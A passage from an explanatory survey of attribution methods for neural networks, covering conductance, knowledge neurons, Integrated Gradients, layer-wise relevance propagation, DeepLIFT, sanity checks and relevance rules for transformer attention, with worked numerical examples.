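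Cond(h) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

where x_i is an input feature and x_i′ its reference value. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula. Since x_i − x_i′ is the rate at which feature i changes with α, the sum of (x_i − x_i′) · ∂h/∂x_i over all features is the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes:

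Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

A program can therefore multiply the slope at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, and add up the products. This is Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer, along a path that the earlier layers determine. The scores within each layer still add up to the total change in the output.

Suppose a single input x rises from 0 to 1, with h1 = x and h2 = ReLU(2x − 1.4). The final activations are again 1 and 0.6, but h2 stays at zero until x reaches 0.7. The sum reaches the cap at x = 0.8, when h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.2, so those values are their conductances. The straight line gave 0.625 and 0.375 for the same final activations and later layers.

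In influence-directed explanations, Leino and colleagues average the slope of the output with respect to a neuron's activation over a chosen set of inputs, without multiplying it by a change in activation. The set can be one image, all the images of a class, or the points on a line from a reference input. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the sign can be wrong. If a neuron's activation of −1 is added directly to the output, the slope is +1 even though the neuron lowers the output. The positive slope is still correct for someone who wants to know how raising the activation would change the output.

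Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded the drop in the raw score of the predicted label. The drops correlated at 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with influence and 0.92 with gradient times activation. The researchers warn that removing filters one at a time artificially favours gradient times activation. In a second test, they removed high-conductance filters together, and an average of 3.7 out of 5,484 was enough to change the label. Removing the ten most influential filters by the measure of Leino and colleagues changed the label for only five of the 100 photographs. The researchers also used each score to pick five filters for training a new classifier. It reached 69% accuracy with filters picked by conductance and 57% with filters picked by gradient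 times activation.

**Knowledge neurons.** Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each MLP neuron at the blank by

score = h · ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂h (αh) dα

where P is the probability of the correct answer. They approximated the integral with 20 steps, kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, and then kept only those that several differently worded prompts for the same fact had in common. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen by activation alone, both changes were under 2%.

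The formula as written moves one neuron at a time, so calculating it exactly would give that neuron's ablation effect. BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons at each position, and scoring them separately for nine prompts would take 6.6 million gradient computations. Dai and colleagues report taking 13.3 seconds per fact, so their program presumably moved many neurons together. Each score would then be a neuron's share of a joint effect, like the 0.625 and 0.375.

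Scores for single neurons can miss dependence in this setting too. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found pairs of knowledge neurons where removing either neuron alone does not significantly lower the probability of the answer, but removing both does, much as h2 matters only once h1 is removed.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) dispute that such neurons store facts. With the same procedure, they traced the difference between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred. They conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. Their objection is to what is inferred from the measured effects, not to the effects themselves, since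 a neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" without storing the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

### Noise and the reference point

Gradients in a deep network can change abruptly between nearby points. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that Integrated Gradients can accumulate this noise along its single fixed path and produce speckled maps. On the image classifier Inception V3, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were often wrong about whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues call Integrated Gradients noisy and computationally demanding on deep models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a relevance-propagation method that needs one backward pass outperformed Integrated Gradients with ten backward passes in almost every setting.

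The noise sometimes has little effect on the ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared Integrated Gradients with the same relevance method on MLP neurons in the language model Pythia-1b. Even with only eight steps of Integrated Gradients, the two methods had 44 of their top 50 neurons in common, and all 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 under both.

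The benefit of the extra steps over a single gradient depends on the task. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, the two approaches predicted the effect of ablating groups of neurons in a digit classifier with almost equal error, but integration with ten steps took 564 seconds instead of 14. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared them on attention heads and MLP blocks in language models, measuring how well the top-scoring components preserve performance when the rest are ablated. On one subject-verb agreement task, Integrated Gradients scored 1.25 and gradient times activation scored 1.21, where higher is better. On addition, the scores were 1.20 and 0.14. A single gradient is a reasonable first pass, but it would be hard to tell when it fails this badly without also running the slower method.

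The reference point can also change the result completely. If the path in the running example starts at (0.5, 0.5), the sum is already 1 and both neurons score zero. On a straight path, any feature that equals its reference value scores zero, so with a black reference image, black pixels score zero even when the object is black. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three reference images on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a measure of how well the scores rank the pixels that matter. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

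Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference point that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. The reference must carry no signal because someone could construct an image of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant", and the attribution scores would then partly reflect the microscope. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews other approaches, such as averaging over many reference points from the data or weighting them by suitability. Averaging makes the attribution scores less dependent on one arbitrary image, but the researcher still has to choose the set. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and ask researchers to report the reference and the path with the scores.

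### Changing the explanation but not the output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that the network's output stayed almost the same while the explanation turned into one of their choosing. In one case, a picture of a dog received the explanation map of a cat. They searched for a small change to the image that minimised

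‖explanation − target‖² + γ · ‖new output − old output‖²

where γ sets how strictly the output must stay put. They tested 100 images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, on the classifier VGG-16. The explanations closely matched their targets, the changes were hardly visible, and every image kept its label. The median change in the output was about 0.001.

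Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to a contour line. Where this surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. In ReLU networks, these surfaces have many kinks. They proved that, for a smoothed network, the change in the normalised gradient is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface.

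This suggests that replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, when computing the explanation could remedy the problem. Doing so recovered the original maps, and maps from the smoothed network were harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted them directly. However, the gradients then describe a slightly different network.

An attacker can also alter the model instead of the image. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that an attacker can freely choose the slopes leading out of that part without changing the model's answers on real images. These attacks target pixel maps, but the function from a hidden layer to the output has the same kinds of kink, so neuron scores may be vulnerable too. The next section covers another check, which randomises the network's weights to see whether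 the explanation changes.

### The impossibility theorem

Scores that satisfy completeness can mislead even when the reference point is sensible and the model was not built to fool the method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who uses one feature's score to infer how the output behaves near that feature's actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

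Two functions of h illustrate the difficulty: A = ReLU(h − 1) and B = 2h − 3·ReLU(h − 1), which rises to 2 at h = 1 and then falls. Both are 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 2. If the reference value is 0 and the actual value is 2, completeness requires h to have a score of 1 for both functions. But at h = 2, a small increase in h raises A and lowers B.

The theorem generalises this to every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. If a rule uses only the scores to decide between two local behaviours, its worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

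The theorem assumes first that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, with a reference value outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The proof adjusts the function outside the neighbourhood to give the score any desired value.

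Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets, because a worst case over all possible networks might never arise in trained ones. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell if the output is sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change raises the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

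The result does not apply to linear models, and the gradient remains reliable for small enough changes. The score of 1 for functions A and B correctly gives the effect of moving h to zero, but reading it as a slope is a mistake. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid it.

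Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a model depends on ten pixels of a watermark, provided that its output cannot change too steeply. The same approach takes far less computation for one hidden neuron, because it only requires overwriting the neuron's activation with a few nearby values and running the later layers again.

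## Relevance propagation in image classifiers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a single backward pass and no reference point from the user, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a reference point and many gradient computations. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to work out how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. The resulting pixel maps can reveal when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues mention a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs.

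The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store all the activations.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score before the softmax, and the relevance of the other output neurons to zero.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. A lower neuron's relevance is the sum of everything it receives.
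4. Repeat step 3 layer by layer until the pass reaches the input, or stop at any layer before that.

If neuron i feeds neuron j with weight w_ji, it contributes w_ji·h_i to the summed input z_j, which also includes the bias b_j. The basic rule gives neuron i

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·h_i / z_j) · R_j

where R stands for relevance and the sum runs over all the neurons that i feeds. The aim is conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output. Bach and colleagues warn that many different divisions satisfy this condition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give an absurd example, in which the first pixel of every image receives the whole output.

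The backward pass computes relevance for every layer, so scores for hidden neurons take no extra computation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) suggests stopping at a hidden layer and adding up the scores of neurons that together represent a concept. For the image classifier VGG-16, the same review reports speeds of 204 explanations per second for LRP, 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

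### The basic rule is gradient times activation

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. Ancona and colleagues derive this from a more general result, but it can also be shown directly by working back from the output. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has relevance h_j·g_j, where g_j is the gradient of the output with respect to h_j. This is true of the output neuron, whose gradient is 1. If j is active, h_j equals z_j, so z_j cancels in the rule and neuron i in the layer below receives w_ji·h_i·g_j. If j is inactive, it has no relevance to pass down. The total relevance of i is therefore h_i times the sum of w_ji·g_j over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is the gradient with respect to h_i. The same relation therefore holds in the layer below, and the argument repeats down to the input.

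The basic rule thus has the weaknesses of the gradient, including zero scores wherever the function is flat. In the running example, y = 1 − m and m = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6. Since m is 0, it contributes nothing to y, so the output's bias of 1 receives all the relevance, and h1 and h2 receive none.

Conservation fails in practice mainly because of biases. With the basic rule, the fraction of a neuron's relevance that reaches the layer below is 1 − b_j/z_j. For the output of the running example, the fraction is 1 − 1/1 = 0. A negative bias on an active neuron makes the fraction greater than 1, so the layer below receives more relevance than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues suggest dividing the bias's relevance among the neurons below if necessary. Samek and colleagues leave it with the bias and describe conservation as approximate.

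### Rules for different layers

The other rules change the proportions. In this table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sums treat the bias as a weight on an extra neuron whose activation is always 1.

| Rule | Fraction of R_j that neuron i receives | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | w_ji·h_i / z_j | last layers |
| Epsilon | w_ji·h_i / (z_j + ε), or z_j − ε if z_j is negative | fully connected layers near the output |
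| Gamma | (w_ji + γ·w_ji⁺)·h_i / Σ_k (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺)·h_k | convolutional layers |
| Positive-only | w_ji⁺·h_i / Σ_k w_jk⁺·h_k | convolutional layers |

The epsilon rule is for neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has two inputs that contribute 5.1 and −5, so their sum z is 0.1. The basic rule gives them relevances of 51 and −50. With ε = 0.1, they receive 25.5 and −25, and the remaining 0.5 is lost. The rule worked poorly when Ancona and colleagues tried it with sigmoid and softplus functions, which are nonzero at zero. It concentrated the attribution on a few features.

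The gamma rule favours positive contributions. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule, which ignores negative weights. Samek and colleagues recommend this preference for convolutional layers because the positive and negative effects of individual pixels are hard to separate in a deep stack of such layers. The positive-only rule can never show that a neuron lowered the output, but Ancona and colleagues found that their image and text classifiers did respond to evidence against a label. The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues is a compromise that multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. It becomes the positive-only rule when β is zero.

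### One function, two networks

We can write the function of the running example in another way:

y = h1 + h2 − n, with n = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

If h1 + h2 is less than 1, n is 0 and y is the sum. Otherwise n subtracts the excess over 1. The output is the same as before for all values of h1 and h2, but the middle neuron is now active, with n = 0.6.

The contributions to y are 1 from h1, 0.6 from h2 and −0.6 from n. The positive-only rule leaves out n and divides the output between h1 and h2 in the ratio 1 to 0.6, so h1 scores 0.625 and h2 scores 0.375. Under the basic rule, n receives −0.6. Because n has a bias of −1, the rule passes down −1.6 from it, with −1 going to h1 and −0.6 to h2. These amounts cancel the 1 and 0.6 that h1 and h2 received directly from y, so both score 0.

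| Rule | Scores of h1 and h2 with m | Scores of h1 and h2 with n |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.56 and 0.34 |
| Positive-only | 0 and 0 | 0.625 and 0.375 |

The basic rule gives both networks the same scores because it inherits the gradient's implementation invariance. The gamma and positive-only rules lack this property, so their scores also depend on how the network computes the function. This dependence might be useful to someone studying the mechanism, since an inactive m and an active n are different mechanisms. But scores of zero describe the first network poorly, because h1 and h2 keep m inactive there. None of the rules gives the ablation scores, which are 0.4 and 0 in both networks.

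LRP's dependence on implementation also matters in real classifiers. Samek and colleagues merge batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, into the neighbouring layers before applying LRP's rules. This rewrites the network without changing its function. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, they report that LRP identified important pixels better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and they attribute the difference to the structure of the two networks.

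### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues developed deep Taylor decomposition to try to justify the choice among the rules, which they say researchers had made mainly by heuristics. The method starts from a root point, an input for which the output is zero. For a classifier of buildings, this could be the original photograph with the building blurred. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point then gives each pixel a score, which is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel at the root point, multiplied by the pixel's change from the root point. Finding a good root point for a whole network is difficult, so they apply the expansion to one neuron at a time.

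For each neuron j, they assume that relevance is proportional to activation, R_j = c_j·h_j, with c_j constant nearby. Neuron i then receives

c_j · w_ji · (h_i − h_i′)

where h_i′ is its value at the root point. The choice of root point determines the rule. As *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) points out, a root point at zero gives the basic rule. Moving the point slightly towards the actual activations gives the epsilon rule. For the positive-only rule, one shrinks the inputs that have positive weights, and leaves the others alone, until the neuron's summed input reaches zero.

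In the second version of the running example, this means shrinking h1 and h2 while n stays at 0.6. The output reaches zero when h1 = 0.375 and h2 = 0.225. The differences from the actual values are 0.625 and 0.375, the same scores as before.

The derivation of the positive-only rule requires zero or negative biases. With a positive bias, a neuron might stay active after all its positively weighted inputs reach zero, and then it has no root point. The first version of the running example has biases of 1, so it doesn't meet this condition. Montavon and colleagues kept the biases at or below zero while training their first test network, which detected one handwritten digit next to another. They proved that the positive-only rule conserves relevance and never produces a negative score when the biases meet this condition.

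*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is valid only if the root point and the actual input lie in the same linear region, meaning that no neuron switches on or off between them. The root point used above fails this test because its h1 + h2 is 0.6, which is below the cap, while the actual sum is 1.6. If the network recomputed n at the root point, n would be 0 and the output would be 0.6 instead of 0. Sixt and Landgraf found the same problem for a substantial number of inputs to a small trained network.

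They also proved that if the root points stay constant when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points can vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. Samek and colleagues regard the theory as a strength of LRP because it lets researchers design a rule for each type of layer. The theory does explain what each rule assumes, but the choice of root point is as open as the choice of rule, so researchers have to justify a rule with experiments.

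### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed to deal with saturation, propagates differences from a reference input. One forward pass on the reference input supplies a reference value for every neuron. The backward pass starts from the difference between the two outputs and divides it by

R_i = Σ_j [w_ji·(h_i − h_i′) / (z_j − z_j′)] · R_j

where the dash now marks values on the reference input. This is the Rescale rule, one of two that DeepLIFT offers for ReLU neurons.

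In the first version of the running example, a reference with h1 and h2 both zero gives m = 1 and y = 0. The actual values are m = 0 and y = 1. The output's bias is the same in both cases and cancels, so m receives the full relevance of 1. The summed input to m has changed by −1.6, of which h1 accounts for −1 and h2 for −0.6, so h1 scores 0.625 and h2 scores 0.375. The second version of the network gives the same scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a counterexample that DeepLIFT does not guarantee such agreement.

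Ancona and colleagues show that the Rescale rule replaces the slope of each non-linear function with its average slope between the reference and the actual value. In their tests, the rule was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, and it needed only one backward pass. It failed in networks that multiply activations together, where the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

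### Randomising the weights

Relevance maps often look convincing because they trace the outline of an object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. If a map stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced, it cannot explain what the network learned.

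They ran the test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient map changed when they randomised the weights. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, produced maps that hardly changed. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how they compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they ranked the pixels by signed score instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, which the random weights do not affect.

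In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes, although the network had learned nothing about what digits look like. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures similar to some of the maps.

### Why the later layers drop out

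Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to LRP and related methods, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network on 200 images. Besides randomising the weights, they explained a random label instead of the correct one. For several methods, including the positive-only rule, the map for the random label was almost identical to the original, with a structural similarity close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

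Their explanation is that, at each layer, the positive-only rule multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the rule gives 60% of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. Starting with all the relevance on the first neuron gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Starting with it all on the second neuron gives the same pairs in reverse order, so after three layers the result is almost the same wherever the relevance started.

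Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying any list of numbers by a rank-1 matrix gives the same pattern, up to overall size and sign. Researchers usually rescale a map before displaying it, which also removes the difference in size. Negative entries can prevent the convergence. If each neuron in the example gave 150% of its relevance to one lower neuron and −50% to the other, the difference between the two starting points would double at every layer.

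To measure the effect directly, they started the backward pass from two random lists of relevances and compared the results at each layer. The similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward rule they tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT. Strongly weighted versions of the alpha-beta rule converged less on VGG-16, but their maps were noisy.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well. This ablation makes their explanation much more convincing than the matrix theorem alone would.

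These tests concern pixels, which the backward pass reaches last. It reaches a hidden layer near the output after only a few matrix multiplications, so relevance scores for that layer's neurons should depend more on the chosen output than pixel scores do.

### Mixed rules and replies

LRP researchers rarely apply the positive-only rule to every layer. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a mixture that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended as best practice, with the basic rule in fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for pixels at the input.

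Sixt and colleagues tested the mixture of basic and alpha-beta rules. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomising the weights changed the maps, but it mostly made whole regions stronger or weaker and left the details within each region the same, because convergence began again at the first convolutional layer. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the mixture did not solve the problem.

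Another remedy, from *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), subtracts a map for all the other labels from the map for the chosen label, which makes the result more specific to that label. Sixt and colleagues reply that this does not remove the convergence itself.

Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, criticise the randomisation test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). A method that returned pure noise would get an almost perfect score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The test therefore favours gradient maps merely because they are noisy.

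Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the weights in the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two equal-sized groups of inputs, and the activations in one are at least ten times those in the other. Their theorem puts the chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more at about 3% at most. In ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carry activations past the randomised weights. When they randomised one late layer of this network, the scores for the 1,000 labels still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a good explanation ought to have stayed similar too.

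Their own evidence comes from an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, nearly reversing the methods' order in the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that results depend on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed.

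Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They would use the test only to detect whether there is any effect, not to rank the methods that show one. That limit is reasonable, but their objections do not account for the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. The experiment with random starting relevances does not change the weights, and on the same networks the basic rule and DeepLIFT produced different maps from the two starting points. A good occlusion score also does not prove that a map is specific to its label. As Sixt and colleagues note, most ImageNet photographs show one kind of object, so a map that highlights everything the lower layers respond to would often highlight the right object.

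*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) suggests that part of the problem comes from reducing the backward pass to one number per pixel. It describes both gradients and the alpha-beta rule as games in which two players choose paths from the output back to the input, and compares networks by how often the players take each path. This comparison distinguished trained from randomised networks even where their pixel maps looked alike.

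## Relevance propagation in transformers

The rules in the previous section divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to weight times activation, which requires fixed weights. Transformers contain several steps that multiply or divide one activation by another, and these steps have no fixed weights.

Attention is the main example. A head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i at each position it can draw on. It then combines them in three steps:

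1. Each position gets a match score, z_i = q·k_i/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, A_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which add up to 1.
3. The output is the weighted sum of the values, O = Σ_i A_i·v_i.

Despite their name, the attention weights are activations, because they change with every input.

### Why the older rules fail

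In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. For a product y = a·b, gradient times activation assigns all of y to a and all of y to b, so the relevance doubles. Steps 1 and 3 are sums of products, and each gated MLP neuron is also a product. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that a head can gain or lose relevance in the backward pass. The amount depends on how the match scores vary together with the vectors the head averages. They expect the two to vary together because the head computes both from the same tokens.

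Normalization causes a greater loss of relevance. Doubling all the inputs to a normalization layer barely changes its output, so the slope in that direction is close to zero. That slope determines the sum of gradient times activation over the inputs, so the scores nearly cancel. Ali and colleagues calculate that the layer keeps a fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

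The softmax poses a different problem. If all N match scores are zero, each attention weight is still 1/N, so part of the output does not come from any input.

These failures occur in trained models. When Ali and colleagues applied gradient times input to a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the scores should have summed to the output, but their sum was almost anticorrelated with it.

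### CP-LRP: freezing the attention weights

Ali and colleagues' solution, known as CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and the basic rule applies to each coordinate:

R(v_i) = Σ (A_i·v_i / O) · R(O)

The sum runs over all later positions that attend to position i. Queries and keys get no relevance. CP-LRP also treats the divisor in each normalization layer as a constant, which leaves only a linear step, the subtraction of the mean. The code marks these quantities as constants and computes gradient times input as usual, which takes no longer than an ordinary backward pass.

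To test the method, Ali and colleagues replaced every token in a text with a placeholder, restored the tokens from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct label along the way. They ran equivalent tests on graphs. CP-LRP had the highest score on all nine datasets. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalization to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. On IMDB, which has full reviews, freezing only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the gain therefore came from the change to normalization, and these results are weak evidence for freezing attention.

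Results labeled CP-LRP can also come from different versions of the method. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations had no relevance rule for the non-linear function in MLP blocks. The paper's rule passes a neuron's relevance unchanged from its activation to its summed input. This agrees with gradient times activation for a ReLU, but not for the smooth functions in many language models.

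### AttnLRP: including the attention weights

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so it ignores how queries and keys determine them. If a neuron affects the output only by changing a query or a key, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives rules for every step of the computation.

**Products.** Each of N factors gets 1/N of the relevance. This equals the Shapley value with zero as the reference value, because whichever factor goes first takes the whole product to zero. For the weighted sum in step 3, the attention weight and the value get equal amounts:

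R(A_i) = Σ_p [A_i·v_ip / (2·O_p)] · R(O_p)

Here p runs over the coordinates of the value vector. The value coordinate v_ip gets the same term, summed over the later positions that attend to it. The query and key share the relevance of each match score in the same way, and the two factors of a gated neuron likewise share that neuron's relevance.

**Softmax.** A first-order Taylor expansion at the actual match scores gives

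R(z_i) = z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i·Σ_k R(A_k))

A hidden bias absorbs the rest of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax should have a bias because its output is not zero when all its inputs are zero.

In normalization layers, relevance passes through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as treating the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero.

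CP-LRP and AttnLRP assign relevance differently in an attention head with two positions. Suppose the match scores are z1 = 1.386 and z2 = 0, which give attention weights A1 = 0.8 and A2 = 0.2. If the values are v1 = 1 and v2 = 0, the output is 0.8. CP-LRP assigns all of it to v1. AttnLRP assigns 0.4 to v1 and 0.4 to A1, and its softmax rule then passes 1.386 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.11 to z1.

| | v1 | z1 | Absorbed by the bias |
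|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 0.8 | 0.3 | none |

The relevance CP-LRP assigns to the value matches the effect of removing it, but CP-LRP doesn't capture the effect of removing the match score. AttnLRP assigns some relevance to both, but less than the effect of removing each.

The softmax rule also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 1.386 from both match scores, they become 0 and −1.386, but the attention weights and the head's output stay the same. AttnLRP now assigns the 0.11 to z2 and nothing to z1.

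AttnLRP nevertheless did well in its developers' tests. They replaced tokens in order of relevance, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. On LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and CP-LRP scored 1.72. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, they scored 10.93 and 7.85. The developers also checked how often the most relevant token lay in the passage that answered a question. For Mixtral 8x7B, this happened in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP, but for Flan-T5-XL the figures were 94% and 91%. They attribute the larger gap for Mixtral to its gated MLP blocks and to the softmax that selects which of those blocks to use.

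In an image transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered much more than the rule for attention. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, which uses a different rule for attention, scored 6.19 with the gamma rule.

### The grouping of a product

The result of AttnLRP's equal split also depends on the order of the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with y = x1·x2·x3, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, x3 gets 12 of the relevance and the product of x1 and x2 gets the other 12, which splits into 6 for each. If the network first multiplies x2 by x3, x1 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

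| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, computed as (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance, computed as 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Relevance, all three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

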